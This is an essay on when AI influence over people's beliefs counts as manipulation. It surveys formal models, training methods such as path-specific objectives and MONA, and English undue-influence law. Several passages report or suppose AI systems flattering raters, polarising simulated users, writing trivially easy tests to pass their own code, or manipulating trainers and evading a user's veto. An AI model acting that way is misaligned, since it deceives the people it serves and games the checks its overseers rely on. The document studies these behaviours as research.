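The commenter suggested that an experience might get less weight if it is unusual and complicated to arrange, and more if it would be complicated to avoid. This seems sensible for extreme cases, but it doesn't settle ordinary ones. Someone in a city has to make some effort to see inside a pig farm, while someone who lives next door to one has to make an effort not to. The same visit would therefore get less weight for the city dweller, for reasons that have little to do with whether it would help either person think.

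Ana's opinion would be +0.25 if she heard about the night route first and −0.25 in the other order, which average to 0 if the two orders count equally. If three-quarters of the ways she might hear about the fares start with the night route, the average is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25, or +0.125. That change might show only that the city prints more leaflets than its critics, so she can't tell from the average whether she has learned something about her considered opinion.

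In the Alignment Research Center's own counterexample, people reason well only in roughly the atmosphere they are used to, and most other mixtures of gases would drive them mad too slowly for anyone to notice. An AI that averaged over all possible atmospheres would conclude that madness was the proper result of reflection. Normal air and the paperclip advertisement are both rare conditions that lead to unusual conclusions, so averaging would discount both. It would also discount the influence of a rare good teacher, or of a correct argument that few people ever come across.

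The researchers respond by favouring the average unless other considerations override it, mainly how closely a situation resembles the conditions to which humans are adapted. They deliberately give no special standing to what would have happened by default, because the default may include manipulation by other people. This avoids the weakness in Harms's baseline, but someone still has to judge which changes from the past are dangerous, since even reading is a very recent human habit.

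The sketch would also feel strange to Ana. If most of her other possible selves disapproved of a conversation, the AI would refuse it, even if she might be glad of it. The report presents the idea as a best guess that needs much more work. The commenter on Byrnes's essay expected it to produce garbage in the limit of very superintelligent minds if people deferred only to future humans, but he thought it might do well enough in practice if they could defer to a trustworthy AI before then. That would help only people who already had an AI they could trust not to steer them.

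### Only the histories without a superintelligence

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI and decision theory, would restrict which possible lives count. In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, he starts by contrasting a person with a computer program. A program's code settles what it will do, and a machine that alters the steps is no longer running that program, whereas different events can make the same person turn out very differently. But the whole collection of life stories that a person could have, under every possible set of influences, depends only on the person, even though each story depends on what happens in it.

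Nesov sets aside those of these stories that don't reflect the person's own decisions, such as ones in which something rewrites her brain. The stories kept are those without superintelligent AI or extremely skilled swindlers, along with some in which her thinking improves in mild and harmless ways. Her decisions across the remaining stories, taken together, are the standard for her legitimate decisions. A real superintelligence could work out what happens in those stories and act on it, but nothing it did in the real world could change them.

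Nesov accepts that the superintelligence couldn't help her reach those decisions either, and that any decision of substance would still have to be resolved "the hard way". If the superintelligence fed its insights into the stories, they would no longer show what she would decide without it. She could ask for such help in some stories, but others would have to lack that option.

Suppose only a superintelligence could work out that many riders can barely afford the increase. In every history without one, Ana hears only about the night route and ends at +0.5. Her legitimate opinion then rests on half the evidence, and a superintelligence that told her the other half would move her away from that opinion. Nesov's filter excludes both a true, relevant fact and a clever lie because they come from an intelligence far beyond her own.

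This may be acceptable for his purpose of showing that human decisions would still matter in a world run by superintelligence. It is less useful to a voter who wants help because she can't find out everything herself. One reader of Nesov's essay also worried that people who defer to an AI would stop developing their own skills. The histories don't directly address this worry, because they only describe what a person would decide in other lives.

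Choosing which histories to keep raises the problem of circularity again. Nesov wants the person to mostly decide what counts as legitimate and how to combine the results, through decisions she makes within the histories. The right collection of histories would then be a fixed point, meaning that the versions of her in it, taken together, would choose that same collection. There can be more than one fixed point, just as *x* = *x*² holds for both 0 and 1. One collection might admit only lives in which Ana has no AI, while another also admits lives with a modest AI tutor, and the Anas in each might endorse their own collection's rule. Somebody choosing between the two would need a starting point that comes from neither.

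### Whose standards should score the help

All these proposals have to choose which version of a person gets to judge the help. Carroll and colleagues put that choice into a formal model, in which they could compare eight answers. The model, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has five parts:

- the states the world can be in;
- the person's possible cognitive states, each written θ, which include her beliefs, emotions and preferences;
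- the actions open to the AI;
- the probabilities that each action leads to each new state of the world and each new θ;
- a scoring rule for every θ, which gives the value of each step by the standards of a person in that cognitive state.

Ordinary models of this kind have a single scoring rule. With several rules, a policy (a plan for what the AI does in each situation) may be best under one and poor under another. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every rule. Bob's case is ambiguous because he now wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, but if he came to believe them, he would want the AI to always show them to him.

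Another example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it until his AI assistant spurs him on. Once he is a poet he dislikes the life, and by his new standards every further step scores −10. If the AI works only for Derek as he was at the start, its best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one. Holding an AI to someone's original standards can therefore require it to change that person, even if the change makes them miserable.

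The eight objectives differ in whose standards they use:

| Objective | Whose standards score a step | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Converting Bob, if later gains repay the first loss |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence that leaves the person pleased with it |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locking in early views, or pushing Derek into poetry |
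| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that moment without the AI | Pushing Derek into poetry, but no progress beyond what people reach alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
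| Privileged reward | One set of standards that someone has picked as correct | Whatever those standards favour, even moving the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | Every set of standards the person could come to hold | Only what none of them rates below doing nothing, which is often nothing |

Harms's stopgap is closest to the constrained objective, but it penalises changes to terminal values, whereas the constraint forbids any change of outlook. Carroll and colleagues list coherent extrapolated volition under privileged reward.

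They think that some common training methods resemble the more permissive objectives. Developers often train a language model on people's ratings of its answers. People give these ratings after reading the answers, so the training is close to using final reward, and the model can get higher ratings by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The same problem can arise over a longer period. Suppose a user called Alice asks her assistant to keep her off unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health until she is happy eating badly, because that could be easier than keeping her off the food.

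Changing how far ahead the AI looks doesn't solve the problem either. A recommender system that considers only the next click will serve clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can take into account that clickbait loses the user's trust. But looking further ahead also gives a system time to make up the reward it loses while converting someone like Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with two sets of standards and a one-way change between them. If the person's average score per step would be higher after the change than the AI could ever make it without the change, then over a long enough period every best policy under real-time reward includes the change.

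ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is their own attempt to permit some influence without deciding which influence is legitimate. A policy passes if, for every θ the person could reach, its expected total score, judged by θ, is at least as high as that of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI has to choose one that can't be improved for any θ without making it worse for another.

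Ana's case shows how demanding this is. In this example, silence scores 0 by everyone's standards. Undecided Ana wants to learn something, so she gives +2 to hearing the facts in either order. The Ana who would come to favour the increase gives +10 to the order that persuaded her and −10 to the order that would have turned her against it. The Ana who would come to oppose it gives the opposite scores.

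If the AI scores the conversation by undecided Ana's standards, the two orders tie and it can pick either one. They also tie under final reward, at +10 each. But if opposed Ana were slightly more grateful and gave +12, the AI would put fact B first for everyone like Ana. It would then be steering them toward opposing the increase only because opponents are easier to please.

ParetoUD rules out both fixed orders, since each scores −10 with one of the possible Anas, but it allows a coin toss. Each persuaded Ana expects ½ × 10 − ½ × 10, or 0, from the toss, which is no worse than silence, and undecided Ana gets +2. With these numbers, the coin toss is the only policy that satisfies the whole definition. But a slightly stronger dislike would rule out the conversation altogether. If each persuaded Ana gave −11 to the order she disliked, she would expect −0.5 from the toss. No mixture of the two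 orders would then satisfy both of them, and the AI would have to stay silent.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can be cautious and allow only influence that every version of a person would accept, which often means doing nothing, or they can make contested judgements about which influence is acceptable. More knowledge wouldn't remove the trade-off, because the model already assumes that the AI knows every set of standards a person could hold and how each would change. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without any theory of what to do when preferences change.

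Another limitation of the model, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, is that each set of standards scores the AI's actions but cannot directly score the change from one set of standards to another. Ana might be happy for the riders' hardship to change her mind but annoyed if the order in which two facts were presented did, and the model has no way to represent that difference.

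## Definitions that look at the helper's aim or the person's own standards

Comparing Ana's opinion with what it might have been leaves out why the helper chose its words. A helper that opens with the night route to win votes for the city moves her as far as one that opens with it out of habit, but most people would object more to the one that wants votes. Under the aim test, a helper therefore steers only if it chooses its words for the conclusion they will produce.

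### Helping without a preferred conclusion

Byrnes considers a test for AI in which the AI would give people relevant information but have no preference about what they end up wanting. The information might still change their desires, but nobody would have chosen it to change them in a particular way. He thinks this fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation well.

A helper who tosses a coin to decide which fact Ana hears first passes the test, although Ana still ends up 0.25 away from where she began. The helper with the habit also passes. The test therefore rules out steering only in the sense of aim, and allows it in the senses of effect and direction.

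Aims are also harder to observe than effects. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews several ways to tell whether an AI intends something. On one definition, a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. To check the last two conditions, researchers need to know what the system expects and what it is pursuing, and a language model rarely represents either in a form they can read.

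Another approach is to change the consequences and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose opening with the night route began to turn people against the fare increase. A helper who wanted votes would start opening with the riders' hardship, while a helper acting from habit would carry on as before. This would be easy to try with simulated listeners but much harder with real ones.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing an intention to the AI based on its designers, the product's purpose, the AI's user, or its foreseeable effects, as in negligence law. Foreseeable effects are probably the easiest to establish. But judging helpers by them would also count the mathematics teacher with her proof as steering, which would lose the distinction the aim test was meant to draw.

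An AI's instructions are also an unreliable guide to its aims. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in long conversations, told some AI assistants to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, and others to put a particular outcome first, such as getting the user to pick a certain option. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its tactics considerably, turning to emotional control when told to put an outcome first. GPT-5.4 behaved much the same under both instructions. That consistency is reassuring when someone gives a model a bad aim, but it also means that telling a model to be neutral may have little effect.

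### Removing the reward for changing someone's mind

An AI can also acquire an aim that nobody gave it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that learned by trial and error on simulated users. It consistently learned to polarise these users with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their new views then succeeded more reliably.

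*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to train an AI without giving it a reason to influence "delicate" parts of the world. Something is delicate if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one example. The method removes the reward for influencing those beliefs, but it does not penalise the AI for changing them or reward it for producing the right ones.

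The method starts with a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the AI's choice, its reward and the variables in between. Arrows run from causes to effects. If a path runs from the choice through some variable to the reward, the AI has an incentive to control that variable. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman discuss a diagram in which an AI earns reward for clicks. Users' opinions affect what they click on, so the AI has an incentive to influence those opinions.

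In training, the designers delete the arrows that lead from the AI's choice to the delicate variable. They then calculate the reward using the value that variable would have had under some default behaviour. The AI's choice still affects the variable in the real world, but the AI isn't rewarded for that effect.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get past. If the agent's calculation instead assumes that the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, pushing gains nothing, and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent notices and takes the short path. It can respond to a change in the delicate variable but has no reason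 to cause one.

Suppose an AI explains a bus fare increase to Ana, and its score is the clarity of its explanation plus four times her final opinion, perhaps because people who favour the increase give higher ratings. Opening with the riders' hardship (fact B) is slightly clearer than opening with the night route (fact A). The default value of Ana's opinion is 0.

| Opening | Points for clarity | Points from Ana's opinion | Ordinary total | Total with her opinion held at 0 |
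|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night route | 3.0 | 4 × 0.25 = +1 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Riders' hardship | 3.2 | 4 × (−0.25) = −1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Ordinary training would teach the AI to open with the night route. When the method holds Ana's opinion at 0, the AI opens with the riders' hardship because it is clearer. The AI no longer has a reason to make her favour the increase, but it still shifts her opinion, and that of everyone like her, to −0.25.

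Farquhar, Carey and Everitt recognise this kind of problem and say their method is safe only if side effects on the delicate variable are unlikely to be bad, a condition they call stability. They tested it on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some. Side effects can also be systematic. If the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise him, an AI whose only aim is to interest him will radicalise him anyway.

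They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and influences pull them in many directions. That seems reasonable for someone who follows politics and has held the same views for years, but less so for a voter who has no opinion yet and is hearing about an issue from a single helper.

To use the method, someone must also draw the diagram, find a way to observe beliefs, and decide which parts of a person to treat as delicate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call that last decision ethically complicated. It matters a great deal for a helper whose job is to explain things, because protecting all of a listener's beliefs would remove any reward for teaching her.

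### Caring whether the listener understands

This is close to Byrnes's reason for rejecting the aim test. He thinks the most important use of very capable AI will be to discover important truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. He doesn't believe an AI can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. He wants it to behave like a disagreeable nerd who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for clearer ways to correct them. Such an AI chooses its words for their effect on people's beliefs, and changing people's beliefs also changes what they want.

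The objection seems partly right. A teacher who doesn't care whether anyone learns is usually a bad teacher. But wanting Ana to understand the bus company's finances is different from wanting her to vote for the increase, and commenters on Byrnes's essay proposed several ways to separate these aims.

One commenter suggested an AI that tries to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments but doesn't try to affect what they conclude. If people understood an argument and some bias still led them to dismiss it, the AI would not try to get around the bias.

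Such an AI might ask Ana to explain both facts back to it and go over whatever she had missed, without considering how she would vote. If the second fact had counted for half because she was too tired to take it in fully, going over it again could give it its full weight, and she would then end at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in either order. If she had discounted it because she thought it partly repeated something she already knew, the AI would check whether she was right about the overlap and let her decide how much weight to give the fact.

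This proposal keeps most of what makes a teacher useful, and it gives developers something to measure other than opinions. But deciding what full understanding includes is difficult. If there are twenty relevant facts and Ana has time for four, somebody has to choose the four. An AI could also treat every disagreement as a sign that it had not explained well enough, and keep explaining until she agreed. Supporters and opponents of the increase could reduce both problems by agreeing beforehand on what an informed voter should be able to explain, though on many issues they would disagree about that too.

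Another commenter pointed out that someone who sincerely believes in a conspiracy theory also wants people to understand it well, and can't tell by introspection that he differs from Byrnes's nerd. So an honest helper that aims only at understanding can still mislead people if its own understanding is wrong.

### Answering only the question

A commenter proposed a different approach, which would limit how far ahead the AI looks. The AI could influence beliefs only in permitted ways that depend on the situation. For example, when helping its developers write the specification for how their models should behave, it could explain the considerations that bear on their questions. But it should ignore what they will do with their new beliefs, including what they will write in the specification. The commenter accepted that this could make the AI's answers worse, but thought such answers would still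 help a great deal.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to train this kind of short-sightedness. At each step, the AI is rewarded for the immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, but not for what happens later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivially easy tests. MONA didn't, because the model's reward for writing the tests didn't depend on whether its code later passed them.

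The same idea would protect Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist. The points that make converting him worthwhile come later, and a short-sighted AI can't count them, so it would have no incentive to start converting him unless the overseer approved. Short-sighted training is therefore a partial answer to Byrnes's worry about gradual change.

MONA does much less within a single answer. It can't stop an AI from telling people what they want to hear, and it leaves the AI with an incentive to sway whoever gives the approval. If Ana rates the explanation herself, the AI still has a reason to open with whichever fact will please her more. If the overseer waits to see how she votes before approving, the incentive to influence her vote returns. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also expect that performance may suffer, because an AI trained this way won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't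 recognise as good.

### Arguing in the open

Sometimes a helper has good reason to express a view about the consequences. The commenter who proposed the limits on looking ahead would sometimes allow this, provided the AI argues openly, in terms a human could understand, and doesn't optimise hard for the result. If the AI thinks the usual reading of the specification will turn out badly, it should leave a note explaining why, rather than frame the whole discussion so that people arrive at a different reading without noticing.

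With Ana, the AI could say that it favours the increase because of the night route, and that the best argument against it is the burden on poor riders. This is steering if we define steering by aim, and perhaps if we define it by direction, so accepting the proposal means giving up the aim test. But Ana knows which side the AI favours and can check its reasons or discount them. This matters because, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues explain, people can't consent to covert influence and may fail to resist it when they would want to.

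An AI can be open about its argument without disclosing everything that makes it persuasive. It could tell Ana its view and still put the facts in the order most likely to persuade her, or pick the most moving of a hundred true examples. The ban on optimising hard is meant to prevent this, but the commenter gave no way to measure how hard is too hard. Asking Ana whether she noticed any influence wouldn't reliably show whether the AI had gone too far, because she may be mistaken about how the system works, and the question itself could prompt her to say yes.

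People also differ in how much pushing they will accept. Someone might welcome a forceful argument about whether to have an operation but resent one about how to vote. This suggests letting the person being helped set the standard.

### Letting the person decide what counts as manipulation

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that path-specific objectives and penalties for unnatural change both leave out what people want their own preferences to be. One person may be glad a music service gave him a taste for jazz, while another may regret that a video service gave her a taste for celebrity gossip. Their preferences could have changed by the same amount, so a designer can tell these cases apart only by learning which changes each user would welcome.

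One commenter on Byrnes's essay turned this into an instruction. The user tells the AI not to do anything to her that she would consider manipulation, and to report doubtful cases so that she can clarify what she means. Nobody would need a general theory of manipulation to use this instruction. Ana might allow stories about individual riders but rule out flattery. If the AI noticed that people who hear about the night route first tend to favour the increase, it would tell her, and she could decide what to do about the order.

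Another commenter replied that an AI can satisfy a person's judgement by shaping it. Suppose the AI wants a future full of pink ponies, and will do whatever produces the most ponies without the user calling it manipulation. The user might never object during their conversations with the AI, but can predict, thinking about the arrangement beforehand, that those conversations will involve severe manipulation.

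The danger comes from searching for the conversation that works best. Suppose an AI could have 1,000 different conversations with Ana, 100 of them manipulative, and she would recognise 99 of those as manipulation. That leaves 901 conversations she would accept, including one manipulative one. An AI choosing among the 901 at random would pick the manipulative one about 0.1% of the time, but an AI choosing whichever produced the most ponies would pick it every time if it was also the most persuasive.

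The commenter who proposed the instruction answered that honest reports leave the user with a veto. The AI would have to tell her that it likes ponies and plans to keep presenting possible futures in ways that make ponies look good. She could accept that or tell it to stop, and she would get more chances later. The commenter thought that if an honest AI that followed the user's instructions still talked her into a future with ponies, she probably likes that future a lot.

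The objector still objected that the AI could steer the user away from asking the question, or arrange for somebody else to ask it. The AI could also commit in advance to a less alarming plan, so that its honest answer would be less alarming too. And the definition of honesty might leave room for strategy.

The defender and the objector disagree largely because they have different kinds of AI in mind. The defender imagines an AI whose main goal is to follow instructions, so it uses its full intelligence to work out what the user would consider manipulation. The objector imagines one that has some other main goal and treats the user's judgement as an obstacle. He thinks current training methods will probably produce the second kind, with users' approval as the goal instead of ponies.

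The veto therefore works well only when the AI is already trustworthy. It is still worth having, because many human helpers, and probably many AI systems, want to respect a person's wishes but don't know what they are, and a report of doubtful cases gives them that information. But the instruction can't be the only safeguard against an AI with an agenda, especially if the AI could gradually change what the person is willing to accept.

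### Trusting a later self

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, approaches the same problem through the trust that people place in their own later opinions. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, he begins with a notion he calls endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's beliefs if she expects that she would adopt them on learning what they are. Bob can also be Alice's later self. For any claim X, she endorses her later opinion if, for every probability p,

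P_now(X, given that P_later(X) = p) = p

If the person learned that she would later give X a probability of 70%, she would give it 70% now. Under the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, rational people should always endorse their future opinions in this way.

Suppose Ana wonders whether the fare increase would save the night route, and plans to read the city's budget. She expects to end up either 80% or 40% confident that it would, with equal chances. If she endorses both results, her confidence now should be their average, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60%. Now suppose she plans to spend the evening with an official who can talk anyone up to 95%, whatever the truth. Her being 95% confident tomorrow would be no evidence about the route, so she doesn't endorse that opinion and should stay at 60%.

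Endorsement also identifies a case that the aim test misses. Demski extends the idea from beliefs to evaluations, so it can apply to Ana's opinion of the fare increase. Suppose she knows that a coin will decide which fact she hears first and how the order affects her. If she learned that she would end up at +0.25, she would learn only how the coin had landed, which is no reason to favour the increase. But if she didn't know about the order effect, she would probably accept her later opinion without question. Whether she endorses an opinion therefore depends on how well she understands what produced it.

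The reflection principle is unrealistic as a rule for humans. People forget things, so Demski wouldn't defer to himself a year from now about what he had for lunch yesterday. Nor would most people defer to themselves when dreaming, exhausted or drunk, which is one reason a contract signed while drunk may be unenforceable. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Demski added the example of someone being gaslit, or deceived into doubting their own memory or judgement. He also gave the example of heroin. Many people who expect they would enjoy it and want more still refuse to try it, because they don't regard that change in their desires as legitimate.

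Demski uses "legitimacy" to mean whatever makes a change of mind deserve endorsement. People may endorse a change that isn't legitimate, or reject one that is, because they make mistakes about which opinions to trust. He thinks an AI that learned to predict what people endorse, and then searched for whatever they would endorse most, would probably exploit some flaw in their judgement. So he treats endorsement as a proxy for legitimacy and doesn't want an AI to maximise it.

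The distinction also affects how an AI should treat correction. Suppose an AI trusts every opinion its trainers will give in future. If it expects them to conclude tomorrow that it should have shut down today, it will shut down today. But it would also trust feedback from people it had manipulated into approving of the manipulation, so it might manipulate them. Demski wants the AI to trust future feedback only to the extent that people arrive at it legitimately. The AI would then gain nothing by manipulating its trainers, because it wouldn't trust the resulting feedback.

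### Why legitimacy may have no short definition

All of this depends on the AI being able to recognise legitimate changes of mind, and Demski doesn't offer a formula for them. He lists dozens of features that can make reasoning more trustworthy. For example, an argument may be logically valid, rest on a few widely accepted assumptions, or survive attempts to disprove it. Many people may find it convincing once someone explains it, or may have had a chance to object and not done so. Another feature is that nobody produced the reasoning to reach a particular conclusion, so the aim test is one consideration among many.

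Demski expects that no simple theory will capture the whole list, just as no simple theory has captured human values. Existing simple theories of rationality tend to leave some complicated choice open. For example, Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, favours hypotheses that a short computer program can express, but somebody has to choose the programming language. Demski describes complexity as a working assumption and says he is open to a simpler theory.

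If legitimacy is complex, developers can't write down a definition and train an AI on it once. They would have to teach the AI what they currently know about good and bad reasoning, have it try to reason legitimately at every step, and work with it to improve their shared understanding. Demski hopes that an AI that is roughly right about legitimacy would help people correct its remaining errors, but he accepts that he still needs to argue for this. An AI that ruled out most ways of manipulating people but missed a few could still be catastrophic, and it would be helping to decide which of its own errors to correct.

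A commenter on Demski's essay doubted that the process would lead to a single final view. People hold conflicting notions of legitimacy, and they can reach different final views depending on how they resolve the conflicts. Suppose Ana thinks she should make up her own mind without pressure from others, but also that she shouldn't judge a policy before listening to the people it would hurt. Spending an evening with riders who can barely afford the bus looks like pressure under the first principle and a duty under the second. She may come to give more weight to independence if she thinks the question over alone, and more to listening if she talks it over with the riders.

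The commenter advised using people's existing notions of legitimacy to resolve the conflicts among those notions, one choice at a time, with each choice seeming legitimate from where they stand. People would have to accept that slightly different starting points could have led them elsewhere. A helper that followed this advice with Ana could point out that her principles conflict and ask which matters more to her here, but it would have to mention one of them first.

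## How the law separates support from undue influence

Courts have no complete theory of legitimacy either, but for centuries they have had to rule on particular changes of mind. A judge may have to decide, for example, whether to uphold someone's decision to sign over a house, refuse a blood transfusion or rewrite a will after talking to a relative. The judge may set the decision aside for undue influence, which means influence strong or improper enough to undermine it. Most of these cases concern property or medicine, but they depend on the same distinction between helping a person decide and deciding for her.

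### From guardians to supporters

The distinction matters especially to disabled people, because international law now favours helping them decide over appointing someone to decide for them. Under guardianship, a person loses the legal power to make some or all of her decisions. A guardian she may not have chosen makes them according to what seems objectively best for her. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people the same legal capacity as everyone else, which means they can hold rights and make decisions with legal effect. It also requires states to give them access to the support they need to exercise that capacity.

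The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) reads the Convention as requiring states to abolish guardianship, so offering support alongside it is not enough. Supporters have to work from the person's will and preferences. If nobody can determine these after significant efforts, the decision should follow the best interpretation of what the person would want, not her best interests. Lawyers still dispute how far the Convention requires this shift, as Craigie (2021) notes in *Conceptualising 'Undue Influence' in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*.

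Article 12 also requires that support be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. When a supporter pushes someone into a decision, the law treats it as that person's own, whereas a guardian's decision is at least openly the guardian's. The Convention doesn't define undue influence, so Craigie compared how the UN committee, disability organisations and the courts of England and Wales understand it. She found five models and added a sixth.

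### Forbidden kinds of influence

The committee looks for signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between the supporter and the person. Craigie calls this a "modes of influence" model because it classifies influence by how it works.

A Scottish good practice guide describes a young woman with a mild learning disability who befriends a group of people who like tattoos. They tell her she can stay in the group only if she gets tattooed, and an artist connected to them persuades her to have several large tattoos, which will leave her struggling to pay her bills. The guide recommends making sure that she has heard all the options, with their benefits and disadvantages, and has a suitable place and enough time to think. Its publisher, the Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland (2024), treats the absence of undue influence as a key element of supported decision-making.

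The guide's remedy is to give the woman information, but she fears losing her friends. She could fully understand the price and permanence of a tattoo and still agree to get one because she doesn't want to be alone. Craigie points out that the recommended support doesn't include helping her manage the friendships or build her confidence.

A list of forbidden methods is easy for supporters to follow, but it misses the influence of people who mean well. A mother might sincerely urge her disabled daughter to agree to sterilisation without threatening or lying to her. Read literally, the list could also prohibit an accurate warning about surgery, since the warning may well produce signs of fear. The list also includes manipulation, the item that most needs a definition.

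### Led but not driven

In English property and contract law, the test is whether the influence overbore the person's will. Sir JP Wilde gave the classic statement in *Hall v Hall*, a nineteenth-century case about a will. He said relatives may appeal to a testator's affection, gratitude or pity, but may not overpower his volition without convincing his judgement, because a testator "may be led but not driven". A testator can be driven without threats. In a later case, *Edwards*, the judge observed that merely talking to a weak and ill testator could tire him into agreeing to anything for the sake of quiet.

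Bypassing is the only one of the four senses of steering that this test rules out. A helper who tells Ana about the night route first, to win her vote for the fare increase, has an aim and an effect. But if the facts persuade her, the helper has not overborne her will.

The test is hard to apply even when a court knows the case in detail. In the Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992), a young woman, T, was 34 weeks pregnant and seriously ill with pneumonia after a car accident. Her mother was a devout Jehovah's Witness, but T had told her father that she was not one. After some time alone with her mother, T told a nurse, unprompted, that she didn't want a blood transfusion. She repeated this that night, after a short ambulance ride with her mother, and signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her. Her baby was stillborn, and T became critically ill and could no longer express a view. Her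 father and boyfriend asked a court to allow a transfusion.

The trial judge found that the mother's pressure had contributed to the refusal, but that T had still made it voluntarily. He allowed the transfusion on the narrower ground that her refusal didn't cover an emergency in which she might die without blood, because staff had told her that she probably wouldn't need it and that there were alternatives. The Court of Appeal upheld his order, but Lord Donaldson, the senior judge, took a different view of the mother's influence. He thought there was abundant evidence for finding that it had invalidated the refusal.

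Lord Donaldson asked whether a patient means what she says, or is saying it for a quiet life, to satisfy someone else, or because persuasion has left her unable to think and decide for herself. He advised doctors to consider how tired, ill or depressed she is and how close she is to the persuader, and to remember that religious arguments from a close relative can be especially forceful. These factors do not show what happened in private. T never said what she and her mother had talked about, and her mother gave no evidence.

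*Mrs U*, another case that Craigie discusses, shows how much pressure the test allows. A man had agreed in writing that his wife could use his frozen sperm if he died. The fertility clinic had ethical concerns and asked him to withdraw his consent, which he did. He died suddenly soon afterwards. His widow argued that the clinic had unduly influenced him. The courts asked whether he had stopped thinking and deciding for himself, and found that he had not.

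Craigie sees this latitude as a problem for supported decisions, because a supporter could do a lot to persuade someone before a court would intervene. She also worries that a judge might make the opposite mistake and treat a person's disability as if it were evidence of undue influence, because the person's mental state is relevant to whether someone overbore their will.

### Decisions that call for an explanation

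Since direct evidence is rare, a court may infer undue influence from the circumstances. The House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001) concerned eight cases in which a wife had put up her interest in the family home as security for her husband's debts or those of his company. Lord Nicholls said that influence is undue whenever the resulting consent should not fairly count as an expression of free will, and that it was impossible to be more precise. But he did set out when suspicion is enough to require an answer:

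1. One person trusted the other to look after her affairs, or the other had some ascendancy over her.
2. The ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily explain the transaction.

Once a court accepts that one person had influence over another and that the transaction between them calls for an explanation, the person with influence has to produce evidence that he didn't abuse his position. The law presumes influence in some relationships, including parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. The requirement that the transaction call for an explanation keeps the courts from treating every birthday present to a parent as suspect.

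In an 1881 case, a father short of money persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge property from a family settlement as security for his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but the circumstances required an explanation. The father didn't appear in court to give one, and the children won.

Craigie thinks this model could suit supported decisions, because a disabled person's relationship with her supporter meets the first condition almost by definition. The result would then depend on which decisions call for an explanation. Courts usually look for a serious disadvantage or signs of wrongdoing. A supporter who pressed someone into a prudent budget would not be questioned, while a person who freely made a risky choice might have to defend it. That conflicts with the right to take risks and make mistakes, which the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities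 insists on.

The model is also of little use for political opinions. A very large gift to an adviser looks strange enough to need explaining, but supporting or opposing a fare increase does not, even if a helper produced that opinion.

### Incapacity and vulnerability

Some English judges have treated a person whose will was overborne by someone else as lacking mental capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. In *Re A*, a woman with a learning disability had stopped using contraception. The court found that she lacked the capacity to decide whether to use it, because coercive pressure from her husband had left her unable to weigh its advantages and disadvantages.

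Asking whether someone can weigh information is more specific than asking whether her will is free. But the Act's test doesn't cover people without an impairment, however much pressure they are under. Where it does apply, it treats the husband's behaviour as a defect in his wife's mind. The UN committee rejects mental incapacity as a reason to deny anyone the legal power to decide.

The courts are unsure about this model. In a case brought by the London Borough of Brent, a young man with cerebral palsy had to decide about a residential rehabilitation placement that his mother strongly opposed. "We are one opinion," she said. A clinical expert thought the young man was so close to his mother that he couldn't conceive of being separate from her, and so couldn't weigh the decision. The court held that he lacked capacity because of his brain injury, and avoided ruling on whether this kind of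 influence can remove capacity.

In other cases the High Court has used its remaining power to protect vulnerable adults, even when they have capacity under the Act. In one, an elderly man, Mr Meyers, wanted to live with his son. There was no evidence that the son had forced him to, physically or verbally, but the judge found that guilt, duty and love had become so distorted between them that the father couldn't make a rational and informed decision. He described the son's influence as malign in effect, if not in intention.

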